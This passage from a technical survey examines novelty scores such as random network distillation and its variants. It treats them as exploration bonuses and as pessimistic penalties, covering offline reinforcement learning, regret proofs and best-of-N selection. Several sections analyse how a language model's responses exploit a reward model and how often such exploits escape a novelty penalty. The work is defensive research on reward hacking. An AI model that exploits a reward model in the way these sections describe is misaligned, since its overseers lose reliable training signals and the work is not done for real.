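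Even if RND exactly matched an ensemble, that ensemble would share the RND networks' architecture. A reward model usually has a different architecture and has learned its own features, so its errors may occur on different inputs. Yu and colleagues address this by training the predictor to imitate the reward model's features instead of random ones.

### Scores that do not follow the counts

Yang and colleagues identified a defect in RND that they call bonus inconsistency. Before training, RND assigns very different scores to inputs that are all equally new. After long training, its scores no longer separate common inputs from rare ones.

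A linear model illustrates the first problem. If the weights of both networks are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared error before training is 2σ²‖x‖², so an input of length 3 starts with nine times the score of an input of length 1. An explorer would at first favour long inputs merely because of their length, although its visits would gradually correct this. The problem also affects penalties, even though they usually come from a predictor that has already finished training. According to Zanger and colleagues' formula, the inputs a penalty is meant to catch, those on which the training data have little influence, keep roughly their starting errors.

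The second problem arises because the target is deterministic. A single example contains everything the predictor needs to match the target at that point, so repeated passes over the data will eventually drive the error there towards zero. In the two-option example, A had 100 trials and B had 4, and subtracting their scores of 0.05 and 0.25 put A ahead. If long training reduced both scores to 0.01, B would lead by 0.05 again. With such scores, an explorer would waste visits on inputs it already knows well, and a cautious learner would choose the poorly supported option.

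Yang and colleagues' remedy, distributional RND, puts randomness back in a controlled form. It uses N fixed random targets instead of one. Whenever an input comes up in training, the method picks one of the targets at random, and the predictor learns to match that target's output. After n occurrences, the best prediction is the average of n random picks. It varies around the mean μ of all the targets' outputs with variance V/n, where V is the variance of those outputs. The expected square of the prediction is therefore μ² + V/n, so

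(f̂² − μ²)/V

has an expected value of exactly 1/n. Here μ and V are easy to compute because the targets never change. The square root of this expression estimates the count bonus 1/√n. If the targets' outputs are +1 and −1 with equal probability, μ is 0, V is 1 and the method reduces to Lobel and colleagues' coin flips.

The estimate can be poor when n is small. Suppose two targets output 1 and 3 for some input, so μ is 2 and V is 1. After one occurrence, the best prediction is either 1 or 3, and the expression equals −3 or 5. These average to the correct value, 1, but neither is useful, and −3 has no real square root. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the high variance at low counts and therefore add a second term, the squared distance between the prediction and μ, which is meant to dominate early in training and for rare inputs.

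In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give a steadier estimate, (f̂ − μ)²/V. At each visit they draw a new target value from a normal distribution, which they describe as the limit of infinitely many targets. In the example with outputs 1 and 3, the estimate is exactly 1 in both cases. They prove that with normally distributed targets, its expected value is also 1/n and its variance is never larger than that of Yang and colleagues' version. However, their final bonus omits the square root, so it shrinks as 1/n, faster than an error margin should.

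Using several targets also makes the starting scores more even. In the linear model, averaging over N targets changes the factor 2 in the expected error to 1 + 1/N. Even with infinitely many targets, half the original gap between a long input and a short one remains, because the predictor's starting output is still random.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect on 100 randomly generated datasets by computing the KL divergence between the scores and the ideal distribution, which is uniform before training and proportional to 1/√n after it. Before training, the average divergence was 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for distributional RND. After training, it was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for distributional RND. Results varied widely between datasets, with a reported spread of about 0.04 for each method after training. In a separate run, the count term alone came closer to the ideal after training (0.040)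 than the full score (0.052). The count term may therefore be enough for a penalty computed only after training.

They also tested the score with both signs. With the score as a bonus, PPO learned faster than with RND and reached higher final scores on Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Venture. It also did better on most simulated robot tasks, though not clearly on an easy pen-turning task.

They used the distributional version as a penalty with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and tested it on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On 18 datasets of simulated robots learning to run or hop, the average score was 16.2 without a penalty, 82.6 with an RND penalty and 86.0 with the distributional version. On six maze datasets, the averages were 0, 60.9 and 76.0, in the same order. In one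 medium-sized maze, the score was 38.5 with RND and 86.2 with the distributional version, and the standard deviation across runs fell from 29.4 to 5.4.

The other agents' scores came from earlier papers, so training details may account for part of the gain. The RND agent in this comparison also differed from the one that Rezaeifar and colleagues found to perform poorly, and researchers disagree about how well plain RND works as an offline penalty.

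The estimate of 1/n applies to inputs that have occurred at least once. For an input that has never occurred, the predictor extrapolates. If it has learned how the average target output varies across inputs, it may still predict μ well, and both terms of the score will then be close to zero.

### Imitation where there were no data

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, call this failure overgeneralization. They trained RND on points that lie on a ring in the plane. A reliable score would be low near the ring and high everywhere far from it. RND gave high scores to some regions outside the ring, but it scored the empty interior as low as the ring itself. This is probably because the interior is surrounded by data. A random network's output usually changes smoothly, so a predictor that matches it all around the ring can also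 match it fairly accurately inside.

This contradicts Burda and colleagues' reply to the objection about powerful training methods, at least for gaps of this kind. In Jeong and colleagues' tests on several simple shapes, distributional RND separated distinct clusters better than RND but still missed interior holes and the gaps between the arms of a spiral.

A novelty bonus gives an explorer little reason to enter a gap like this, but under a novelty penalty, optimization can find it. Suppose one response in a hundred has an inflated reward and falls into such a gap. Best-of-N has about a 10% chance of drawing at least one of these responses with ten samples, and more than a 99.99% chance with a thousand. Since the penalty doesn't lower their ranking, one may well be selected.

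Jeong and colleagues explain overgeneralization by analysing the target and the predictor together. With a single training input, their formula for the expected score of a new input reduces to

1 − 2ac + a²,

where c is the correlation between the target's outputs at the two inputs, a is the weight the predictor gives to the training input, and the target's variance is 1. If a and c are both 0.95, the score is about 0.1, so the new input looks familiar. If a is still 0.95 but c is only 0.2, the score is about 1.5. A predictor that generalizes broadly is therefore not a problem by itself. The score collapses when the target varies in a way that the predictor can extrapolate.

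For inputs in the training data, the score can also be split into separate contributions. Jeong and colleagues break the predictor's behaviour down into patterns of values across the training inputs. Each pattern has a number s, which is large if the predictor learns that pattern easily. The pattern's contribution to the score is proportional to

(λ/(s + λ))² × the target's variance in that pattern,

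where λ is the strength of the regularization that limits how closely the predictor fits. The first factor acts as a filter. With λ = 0.1, a pattern with s = 10 keeps about one ten-thousandth of the target's variation, while one with s = 0.01 keeps 83%. Standard RND usually gives both networks the same architecture, so much of the target's variation is likely to fall in patterns the predictor learns easily, where the filter removes it. The hard patterns would let the error through, but the target has too little variation there to produce one.

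Their remedy replaces the target network with random Fourier features. Each output is √2·cos(ω·x + b), where the entries of ω are random normal numbers with standard deviation 1/α, and b is a random shift. The correlation between the target's outputs at two inputs a distance r apart is exp(−r²/2α²), which is 0.61 at a distance of α and 0.01 at three times that distance. The bandwidth α therefore sets the distance at which an input starts to count as new. On the simple shapes, this target separated the data from the surrounding empty regions more clearly than standard RND.

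To rule out the third source of error, a model that is too limited, Burda and colleagues chose a target that the predictor could match exactly. The remedy from Jeong and colleagues partly reverses this choice by deliberately making the target harder to match. Their filter formula applies to the training inputs, so extra variation in the hard patterns also raises the score of familiar inputs unless the predictor fits them almost perfectly. Too small a bandwidth could therefore reduce missed novelties but increase false alarms. It could also make noise look new, and Jeong and colleagues state that their method does not by itself solve the noisy-TV problem.

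As a penalty with SAC, the Fourier version averaged 87.8 on the D4RL locomotion datasets, about two points above distributional RND, and was best or second best on 17 of the 18. On the mazes it averaged 76.6, compared with 76.0 for distributional RND and 76.9 for ReBRAC, a strong method that instead penalizes departures from the actions in the data. Jeong and colleagues took the competing scores from earlier papers and tuned the bandwidth and the penalty strength for each dataset, so the two-point lead is weak evidence that the new target is better. The RND penalty averaged 82.5 on locomotion and 61.0 on the mazes, so the gain over it is more convincing, especially on the mazes.

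The paper compares the method, used as an exploration bonus, with RND and distributional RND on four Atari games and four robot-arm tasks, using five runs each. On Montezuma's Revenge, the method's score was still rising when the others had levelled off. It learned faster early in training on Venture and Freeway but had no clear advantage on Frogger. It was the only method to reach 80% success at pushing an object to a goal.

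The best bandwidth differed between the exploration bonus and the penalty. For exploration with the robot arm, a bandwidth of 1 worked best, and agents with bandwidths of 2 and 3 took over 75% longer to reach 50% success. For the penalty, tested on three datasets of random behaviour, a bandwidth of 2 gave the best average, 27.4, against 25.8 for a bandwidth of 1. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a sharp boundary helps an exploring agent detect nearby unvisited states, while a smoother score suits offline data with broad coverage.

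These experiments also differed in their tasks and inputs, since the bonus used states alone and the penalty used states together with actions. On the mazes, the best bandwidths for a penalty were far smaller, between 0.001 and 0.1. The scale of the data explains part of the variation in the best bandwidth. On 10 of 17 locomotion datasets, setting the bandwidth to half the median distance between data points did about as well as the best tuned value. When a third and a fifth of that distance were also tried, the best of the three settings did about as well on all 17.

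## What the guarantees require when the sign changes

In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, the bandwidth that suited a bonus did not suit a penalty. The mathematical guarantees for bonuses and penalties also place different requirements on the score. Both assume that the score bounds the error of every estimate, and both limit the learner's loss to twice the score of a single option. That option is the one the learner takes if it adds the score, and the best option if it subtracts the score.

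### Two short proofs

Let μ(a) be the true value of option a, m(a) its average reward in the data, and b(a) an error margin, so that m(a) is never further than b(a) from μ(a). Let a* be the best option. An optimistic learner picks the option c with the largest m + b, and therefore

μ(a*) ≤ m(a*) + b(a*) ≤ m(c) + b(c) ≤ μ(c) + 2b(c).

The outer steps use the margin, and the middle step holds because c has the largest total. The learner loses at most 2b(c). A pessimistic learner picks the c with the largest m − b, and the same reasoning gives

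μ(c) ≥ m(c) − b(c) ≥ m(a*) − b(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2b(a*),

so it loses at most 2b(a*). Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe the pessimistic bound as folklore and note that proofs for optimistic learners use the same logic.

In the two-option example, A averaged 0.60 over 100 trials and B averaged 0.65 over 4, with scores of 0.05 and 0.25. If each true value lies within one score of its average, the pessimist loses at most 0.10 when A is better and at most 0.50 when B is better. Replacing the scores with Hoeffding margins at 95% confidence for each option raises these limits to 0.27 and 1.36. The second limit is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can never exceed 1.

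### Why an explorer's bonuses add up slowly

An explorer chooses repeatedly, and its total loss, called regret, is at most twice the sum of the bonuses on the options it takes. This sum grows slowly because each visit to an option shrinks its next bonus. With a bonus of 1/√n, the bonuses for the first 10,000 visits to an option add up to less than 200, or about 0.02 per visit. In problems with many steps, the sum covers the bonuses along the agent's own path, and the bound includes another term to account for chance.

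Elliptical scores need another argument because an input may never repeat exactly. Recall that Λ is the matrix that records how much data lies in each direction. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the scores of successive inputs, each computed just before that input joins Λ. The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of their squares:

min(1, s₁²) + … + min(1, sₙ²) ≤ 2 log(det Λₙ / det Λ₀).

*The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2020) calls the lemma a key component of regret analysis for learners of this kind. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) gives a short proof. Adding an input with score s multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + s², and min(1, s²) is never more than 2 log(1 + s²). Summing the logarithms over all the inputs gives the lemma's bound.

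The lemma assumes that the starting matrix Λ₀ is positive definite, so it gives every direction some weight. The small multiple of the identity that researchers add to Λ ensures this. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) proves a version that allows a starting matrix close to zero. The lemma also assumes that no feature vector is longer than some fixed L. With d features and Λ₀ = λI, the right-hand side is then at most 2d log(1 + nL²/(dλ)).

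For d = 10 and L = λ = 1, the squared scores of 10,000 inputs add up to at most 138. The scores themselves therefore add up to at most √(10,000 × 138), or about 1,180, so they average less than 0.12. After a million inputs, the average is at most about 0.015. These bounds don't depend on the rewards, and they hold for any order of inputs, even one designed to keep the scores high.

The lemma requires every scored input to be added to the matrix, but an offline learner's matrix never changes. If its policy keeps choosing an input of length 1 in a direction without data, the score is 1 every time, and the scores add up to 10,000 over 10,000 uses.

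### The loss that remains with a fixed dataset

Jin and colleagues extend the pessimistic argument to problems with H steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state and subtracts a penalty Γ. It then picks the action with the highest result in each state. They call Γ a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the possible datasets, the estimate's error is at most Γ for every state, action and step at once. The bound has to hold everywhere because the policy could choose any of these actions.

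They also split the loss of any offline learner into three parts. With a single step, let q(a) be the learner's estimate for option a after any penalty, and c the option it chooses. The loss μ(a*) − μ(c) is then the sum of:

- q(c) − μ(c), the overestimate of the chosen option, which they call spurious correlation;
- μ(a*) − q(a*), the underestimate of the best option, which they call intrinsic uncertainty;
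- q(a*) − q(c), the optimization error, which is never positive if the learner picks the highest estimate.

Spurious correlation arises because the learner chooses an option using the same data that contain the error, as in the bandit whose options were all worth zero. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the data, so it isn't correlated with the error in this way. The table shows the calculation for option A, whose true value is 0.60, and option B.

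| Learner and B's true value | Choice | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimization error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, B worth 0.50 | B | 0.15 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Penalty, B worth 0.50 | A | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty, B worth 0.80 | B | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty, B worth 0.80 | A | −0.05 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

A valid penalty keeps every estimate at or below the true value, so the spurious correlation is zero or negative. But the best option's estimate can be too low by up to twice its penalty. Jin and colleagues' theorem therefore bounds the loss by twice the expected sum of penalties along the optimal policy's path.

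Jin and colleagues prove that a constant times the elliptical score is a valid quantifier for problems that are linear in known features. The constant is proportional to dH√log(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of recorded trajectories. If the data cover the optimal path in proportion to K, the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, so four times as many trajectories halve the bound on the loss. Extra data about unrelated actions don't help. They also show that no method can improve on this by more than factors of d and H in linear problems.

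The theorem assumes only that the data come from the environment in which the policy will act. It makes no assumption about coverage, but its limit is useful only when coverage is good, and acting on the policy does not improve coverage.

A good policy that isn't quite optimal can also serve as the standard. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, whereas the usual guarantees without pessimism need good coverage of every policy. Suppose B is worth 0.80, and A is worth 0.20 less but is well covered. The pessimist's loss is at most 0.20 plus twice A's score, or 0.30, which is tighter than the 0.50 limit from B's score.

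### One large overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general bound that shows why overestimates and underestimates matter differently. Let f be the true quality of each candidate and g the estimate that the learner maximizes. The loss is at most

min over x of [f(x*) − g(x)] + max over x of [g(x) − f(x)],

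where x* is the truly best candidate. The minimum is small if even one good candidate has an estimate that isn't much too low. The maximum is small only if no candidate at all has an estimate that is much too high. The learner can afford to underrate many good candidates, but one badly overrated candidate may win.

Buckman and colleagues apply this to policies, with a penalty weight α that ranges from 0 (no penalty) to 1 (full penalty). The limit on the loss becomes the sum of two terms. The first is the smallest value, over all policies, of the policy's shortfall plus (1 + α) times its uncertainty. The second is (1 − α) times the largest uncertainty of any policy. If A is the better option, the limit is 0.05(1 + α) + 0.25(1 − α), which falls from 0.30 with no penalty to 0.10 with a full one.

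According to the formula, α = 1 is always best, because the largest uncertainty is at least as large as that of any policy that could attain the minimum. Buckman and colleagues still expect the best setting to generally lie between the extremes. This is probably because real errors are usually smaller than the margins a proof needs, so a full penalty is often too cautious.

Buckman and colleagues argue that the worst case for learning without a penalty is common. In most realistic tasks, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the dataset contains little information about most of them. Some bad policies will therefore look excellent by chance, and the learner is likely to pick one.

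They also analyse penalties on any departure from the actions in the dataset, which are closely related to the KL penalty. Such a penalty is in effect a crude uncertainty score that ignores how much data there is for each action. It can also be so strong that, with a discount factor of 0.99, their version reduces to copying the dataset's behaviour once α reaches 0.01. Unlike training with a penalty based on uncertainty, training with this one may fail to find the optimal policy even with unlimited data.

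### What a wrong score costs

So far the scores have been correct. The table compares the consequences of two errors: a missed novelty, where B is scored as if it had 100 trials, and a false alarm, where A is scored as if it had only 4. A is worth 0.60 in every case.

| Situation | Learner that adds the score | Learner that subtracts the score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores, B worth 0.50 | Tries B about 8 to 15 times, then returns to A | Chooses A and loses nothing |
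| Correct scores, B worth 0.80 | Tries B and stays with it | Chooses A and loses 0.20 at every use |
| Missed novelty on B, B worth 0.50 | Tries B two or three times, then returns to A | Chooses B and loses 0.10 at every use |
| False alarm on A, B worth 0.50 | Gives A some extra trials, at no extra loss | Chooses B and loses 0.10 at every use |

As before, the optimist returns to A at about B's twelfth trial if B's average has fallen to 0.50. If the new rewards average 0.50 but the four lucky early ones still count, the return takes about 19 trials. When B's novelty is missed, its total starts at only 0.70, so a couple of disappointing rewards bring it below A's 0.65. The pessimist compares 0.60 for B with 0.55 for A, chooses B, and receives no further rewards that could change the comparison.

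In the last row, the false alarm lowers A's result to 0.35, just below B's 0.40. A penalty that is too large on a familiar option can thus push a cautious learner towards a less familiar one.

An explorer does waste visits if the false alarm falls on a poor option. Suppose 100 trials have shown that a third option is worth 0.45, but its score is still 0.25. Its total of 0.70 exceeds A's, so the explorer visits it three more times before the total stops exceeding A's, losing 0.15 in reward each time. These visits correct the error only if they lower the score.

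Self-correction can also fail when the novelty score overcounts an option's trials. Suppose B is worth 0.80 but, through bad luck, averaged 0.50 over its 4 trials. The correct bonus raises its total to 0.75, so the explorer tries it again and discovers its value. If the score credits B with 100 trials, the total is only 0.55, and the explorer may never return to it. Missed novelty can also do lasting harm to a cautious learner when an option looks better than it is, and picking the highest estimate favours such options.

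### How search finds the misses

A small miss rate matters more in a larger search. Suppose that 1% of a language model's responses exploit the reward model, with rewards high enough to be selected unless they are penalized, and that the novelty score misses 5% of these. Then one response in 2,000 exploits the reward model and escapes the penalty. If responses are independent, the chance of drawing at least one such response in N samples is 1 − 0.9995ᴺ.

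| N | Chance of at least one exploit | Chance that at least one escapes the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 0.8% |
| 512 | 99% | 23% |
| 4,096 | over 99.9% | 87% |

The penalty helps a lot at every sample size, but a score that misses 5% of exploits is much less adequate at 512 samples than at 16. To keep the chance of an escape below 1% at 512 samples, the score could miss only about 0.2% of exploits.

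False alarms become less important as the search grows. Suppose that 1% of responses are excellent and the score wrongly rejects a fifth of them. With 16 samples, these false alarms raise the chance of having no usable excellent response from 85% to 88%. With 512 samples, they raise it from 0.6% to 1.6%. This matches Buckman and colleagues' bound, in which one good candidate with a fair estimate is enough. More samples don't help if the score wrongly rejects every excellent response to a prompt.

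Misses may also cluster. If the score misses every exploit on 5% of prompts and none on the rest, the overall failure rate at 512 samples is about 5% instead of 23%, but the system fails on nearly all the affected prompts. Reinforcement learning against the reward model can be worse than either case. Training makes highly rewarded responses more likely, so missed exploits don't stay at one in 2,000 samples.

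The danger remains even if the reward model is accurate on average. A reward model that overrates 1% of responses by 0.5 and is exactly right about the others has a mean squared error of only 0.0025. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on what any method can achieve given such an average error, measured on the starting model's own responses. They define a coverage coefficient C, which for a single target response is 1 divided by the probability that the starting model produces it. For every method, there is some problem on which the loss is at least a quarter of √(C × mean squared error). If the target has a probability of 1%, C is 100, and with the error of 0.0025 this minimum loss is 0.125.

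Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical size. Their pessimistic alternative, whose quality doesn't decline as N grows, uses rejection sampling to penalize responses whose probability rises too far above what the starting model assigns them. The guarantee covers this form of pessimism but not a novelty score, because the penalty depends on the starting model's probabilities.

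### The case that all three rules are equally good

A limit on the pessimistic rule's loss doesn't prove that other rules do worse. Xiao and colleagues tested the case for pessimism by comparing optimistic, pessimistic and greedy rules for choosing among k options using a fixed dataset. The greedy rule ignores uncertainty and picks the option with the highest average.

They first judged the rules by minimax loss, the largest expected loss over all problems with the given numbers of trials. No rule can bring this below the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of trials of the least-tried option. All three rules, and every rule in between, achieve this order up to a logarithmic factor. This is because four trials are too few to determine whether B is good or bad. An optimistic rule does badly if B is bad, a pessimistic rule does badly if B is good, and their worst-case losses are about equally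 large.

The rules differ on individual problems. The pessimistic rule does well if the data contain many trials of at least one good option. The optimistic rule does well if the data contain many trials of every option worse than some good option, because it can then rule out the bad options and choose an untried one. The bound for the greedy rule is small only if the data contain many trials of both a good option and every option worse than it, in which case the other two rules also do well.

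Data that satisfy only the optimist's condition are rarer. Xiao and colleagues consider a dataset in which m of the k options, chosen at random, have unlimited trials and the rest have one each. The pessimist's bound is then lower than the optimist's with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This probability is one half for two options, but over 99% for ten options with five well tried. This result compares upper bounds, but their simulations of actual losses showed the same pattern. With two options, each rule was best on half the problems, and the pessimist's share approached 100% as the number of options grew.

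Real datasets are not random subsets, and the optimistic rule can perform best even with many options. In simulations with 100 options, it did best when the data contained very few trials of the best options and many of the rest. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem, because any rule that performs well on one problem has a loss on some other problem that is arbitrarily many times larger than necessary.

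Pessimism does beat the other two rules under a criterion called weighted minimax, which divides the loss on each problem by the error that would remain in estimating the best option's value if we knew which option was best. In the example, this error is roughly 0.05 if A is best and 0.25 if B is, so a loss counts about five times as much when A is better. Under this weighting, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a factor of √log n, where n is now the total number of trials, while the other two rules can be worse by any factor.

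The weighting gives little importance to the losses that pessimism causes by passing over good options that have little data. It suits someone who mainly wants to avoid doing worse than the data already allow. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) reports a related result, that the pessimistic rule adapts optimally to a wide range of datasets, except those in which more than half the trials are of the best option. On those datasets, choosing the most tried option converges exponentially fast.

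### When a greedy learner may be enough

Newer results show that, under some conditions, training a language model requires neither a novelty bonus nor a novelty penalty. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study training with the usual KL penalty, which has strength 1/η and uses the starting model as the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can change the probability of any response by at most a factor of e^η, so it can't concentrate on a response that the reference model almost never produces. Wu and colleagues prove that a learner can fit the reward to human comparisons and optimize it greedily, and that its error shrinks at the same rate as under pessimism.

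This guarantee depends on a strong KL penalty. The number of comparisons that suffices grows with η·e^(2η), so weakening the penalty from η = 1 to η = 10 multiplies it by more than 600 million. The proof also assumes that the true reward is among the functions the learner can fit. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models probably violated this assumption, because they were smaller than the gold model that labelled their data. The proof measures loss with the KL penalty included. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which had six possible actions and η = 1, the greedy learner had a slightly higher total loss than the optimistic learners.

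*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) goes further and evaluates only the response that the reward model ranks highest. It proves that, without any pessimism, the expected loss of this choice falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. This seems to conflict with the proof that best-of-N deteriorates when N is large, since best-of-N approaches the same choice as N grows.

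The assumptions explain the difference. Huang and colleagues allow any reward model whose average error is small, so large errors may remain on rare responses. Kang assumes that the true reward is in the fitted class, and that every reward function in the class scores its best response above all others by at least a fixed margin. Enough comparisons then eliminate every function that ranks the wrong response first, but the number needed may be very large. If two functions differ only on a response that the reference model produces once in a million samples, the comparisons will rarely include it, and the exponential rate will be tiny.

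Pessimism is also less necessary if a policy can learn after deployment. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) show this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with two options. One gives a reward half the time, and the other never appears in the data. They trained an ensemble of reward models, which disagreed about ten times more on the unseen option. When the penalty was large enough, the agent chose the familiar option in all 100 test rounds, regardless of the other's value.

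Ni and colleagues compared the cautious agent with a Bayesian agent, which trained on the whole range of rewards that were plausible under the ensemble and could remember what happened during the test. The Bayesian agent briefly tried the unseen option and then settled on the better of the two. It earned slightly less than the cautious agent when the unseen option was worse and clearly more when it was better. Best-of-N in its usual form can't try an option and then adjust, because the system returns one response and never observes its true reward.

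## Novelty penalties in offline reinforcement learning

In a bandit, each option has a single estimate, so a pessimistic learner can only subtract the novelty score from that estimate. An agent that acts over many steps learns from both the reward for the current action and the estimated value of the next one. Exploration methods add the novelty score to the reward. Rezaeifar and colleagues point out that subtracting it from the reward does almost nothing offline, so a penalty must be applied elsewhere in the learning rule.

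### Penalizing the next action

An offline learner trains on recorded transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. DQN, for example, moves Q(s, a), its estimate of the value of taking a in s, towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action a′. Reversing the sign of an exploration bonus b changes this target to

r − b(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′).

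The pair (s, a) comes from the dataset, where a well-trained predictor has almost no error, so the penalty is close to zero. The next action a′ is whichever one has the highest estimate, and it may not occur in the dataset at all. Overestimates enter the target through a′, and this penalty does not reduce them. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the next action:

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)].

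Suppose r is 1 and γ is 0.9. In the next state, a familiar action has a value of 10 and a score of 0, while an unfamiliar one has an inflated estimate of 14 and a score of 6. With the penalty in the reward, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6. With the penalty on the next action, the unfamiliar action's value falls to 14 − 6 = 8, so the target uses the familiar action's value and is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The policy needs the same subtraction when it chooses actions, since otherwise it would choose the unfamiliar one.

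The two forms are equivalent if the learner can update every state-action pair exactly. Let Q be the values learned with the penalty in the reward, and define U = Q + b. Replacing Q with U − b throughout the first update gives the second. Both forms then choose the same actions, and both converge to the policy with the highest discounted sum of r − b. The table-based algorithm in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) updates all pairs, including those that never occur in the data, so it can subtract its penalty from the reward.

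A neural network trains only on the recorded pairs and extrapolates to the others. If the penalty is in the reward, the large scores of unseen pairs never enter the training targets. They can enter if the penalty is on the next action, because the learner then computes the score directly for whatever action the policy proposes.

### A limit case of KL regularization

Many offline methods instead penalize the KL divergence between the learned policy and the one that produced the data. Rezaeifar and colleagues show that a novelty penalty is a limit case of this approach. They construct a reference policy that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−βb/τ), so familiar actions are likely and unfamiliar ones unlikely. They then penalize the KL divergence from this reference policy with strength τ. A policy that always takes action a pays

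βb(a) + τ log Σ exp(−βb/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions in that state. As τ approaches zero, this cost approaches β times the difference between b(a) and the lowest score in the state. If some action in the state has a score of zero, the cost is simply βb(a).

For example, suppose β is 1 and two actions have scores of 0 and 2. At τ = 1, the reference policy takes the unfamiliar action 12% of the time, and the total penalty for always taking it is about 2.13. At τ = 0.1, the reference probability of that action falls to about two in a billion, but the penalty's weight is ten times smaller, so the total is 2.00.

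The reference policy here comes from the prediction-error score, not from how often each action occurs, so an ordinary KL penalty can be large where a novelty penalty is small. If an action makes up 1% of the data, always taking it gives a KL penalty towards the data-collecting policy of log 100, or about 4.6, times the penalty strength, but the action's prediction-error score may be close to zero.

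The KL form also subtracts the lowest score in each state, so it ignores the novelty of the state itself. This doesn't matter when all training states come from the dataset, but it does when a learned model generates new ones.

### The dispute over random network distillation

Rezaeifar and colleagues tested whether RND recognizes unfamiliar actions, using data from a simulated two-legged walker. The scores of recorded actions hardly differed from those of random actions, recorded actions with added noise, or recorded actions shuffled between states. The researchers suggested that RND had worked in exploration because random networks extract useful features from images, and that this may not carry over to a robot's movements.

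They replaced it with a conditional variational autoencoder. This network compresses a state-action pair into 12 numbers and reconstructs the action from those numbers and the state. The novelty score is the squared reconstruction error. It was mostly higher for altered actions than for recorded ones, and it rose as they added more noise.

They combined this penalty with TD3, a learning algorithm for continuous actions, and tested the agent on D4RL. On 12 locomotion datasets it averaged 50.3, compared with 52.3 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. On 12 datasets of a simulated hand it averaged 42.6, compared with 40.3 for CQL. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Most of the hand score came from expert demonstrations and a pen-turning task. With human or imitated demonstrations of hammering, opening a door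 or moving a ball, the agent scored almost zero, as did most of the other methods.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the separation test on the same walker dataset and got the opposite result. RND gave clearly higher scores to random and noisy actions and separated them about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. They found that the predictor in the code released by Rezaeifar and colleagues had two fewer layers than the target, which could explain the earlier result. Such a predictor may be unable to match the target even on the recorded actions, so familiar actions would also have large errors. This explanation is tentative because the earlier paper does not list the RND settings used for its published results.

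On these tasks, Nikulin and colleagues found that a predictor larger than its target sometimes matched the target even on unfamiliar actions, which weakens the penalty. They therefore gave both networks similar sizes. The separation tests used only random or altered actions, which may be easier to detect than actions a policy finds by training against the score.

### A penalty must also guide the policy

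The RND penalty separated familiar from unfamiliar actions, but when Nikulin and colleagues added it to SAC, the agent still scored below CQL. They suspected that the policy could not find the actions with low penalties.

Exploration experiments had not revealed this problem. A PPO agent with an RND bonus visits a state, receives the bonus as a number and makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. Its update does not depend on how the bonus would change if an action were slightly different. SAC and TD3, however, compute the gradient of the penalized value with respect to the action and adjust the policy in that direction.

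A score can therefore identify unfamiliar actions perfectly and still be useless to such an agent. Suppose the score is 0 for actions within 0.1 of a recorded one and 1 for all others. If the policy's current action is 0.5 away, the gradient of the score is zero, so the agent can't tell which way to move. A method that only compares a list of candidates would not have this problem, because it needs the right ranking and not a gradient.

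To isolate the problem, Nikulin and colleagues removed the critic, the network that estimates values. They trained the policy only to reduce the novelty score and, as is usual in SAC, to keep its actions varied. They expected the score of the policy's actions to fall to that of the recorded actions, and the policy to imitate the recorded actions. They ran the test on three locomotion datasets, varying how the fixed random network combined the state with the action.

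The usual method is to concatenate the state and the action into one list of inputs. When the target used concatenation, the score stayed far above its level on the recorded actions, and the policy failed to imitate those actions, sometimes even moving further away from them. Two other ways of combining the inputs also failed. Of the methods tested, only feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) let the policy reduce the score and copy the recorded behaviour.

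In FiLM, the network first processes the action into a list of features h. The state then determines a scale and a shift for each feature, giving

γ(s) × h + β(s),

where γ and β are functions of the state, unrelated to the discount factor and penalty weight above. If a feature of an action is 2, one state might turn it into 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 and another into −2.

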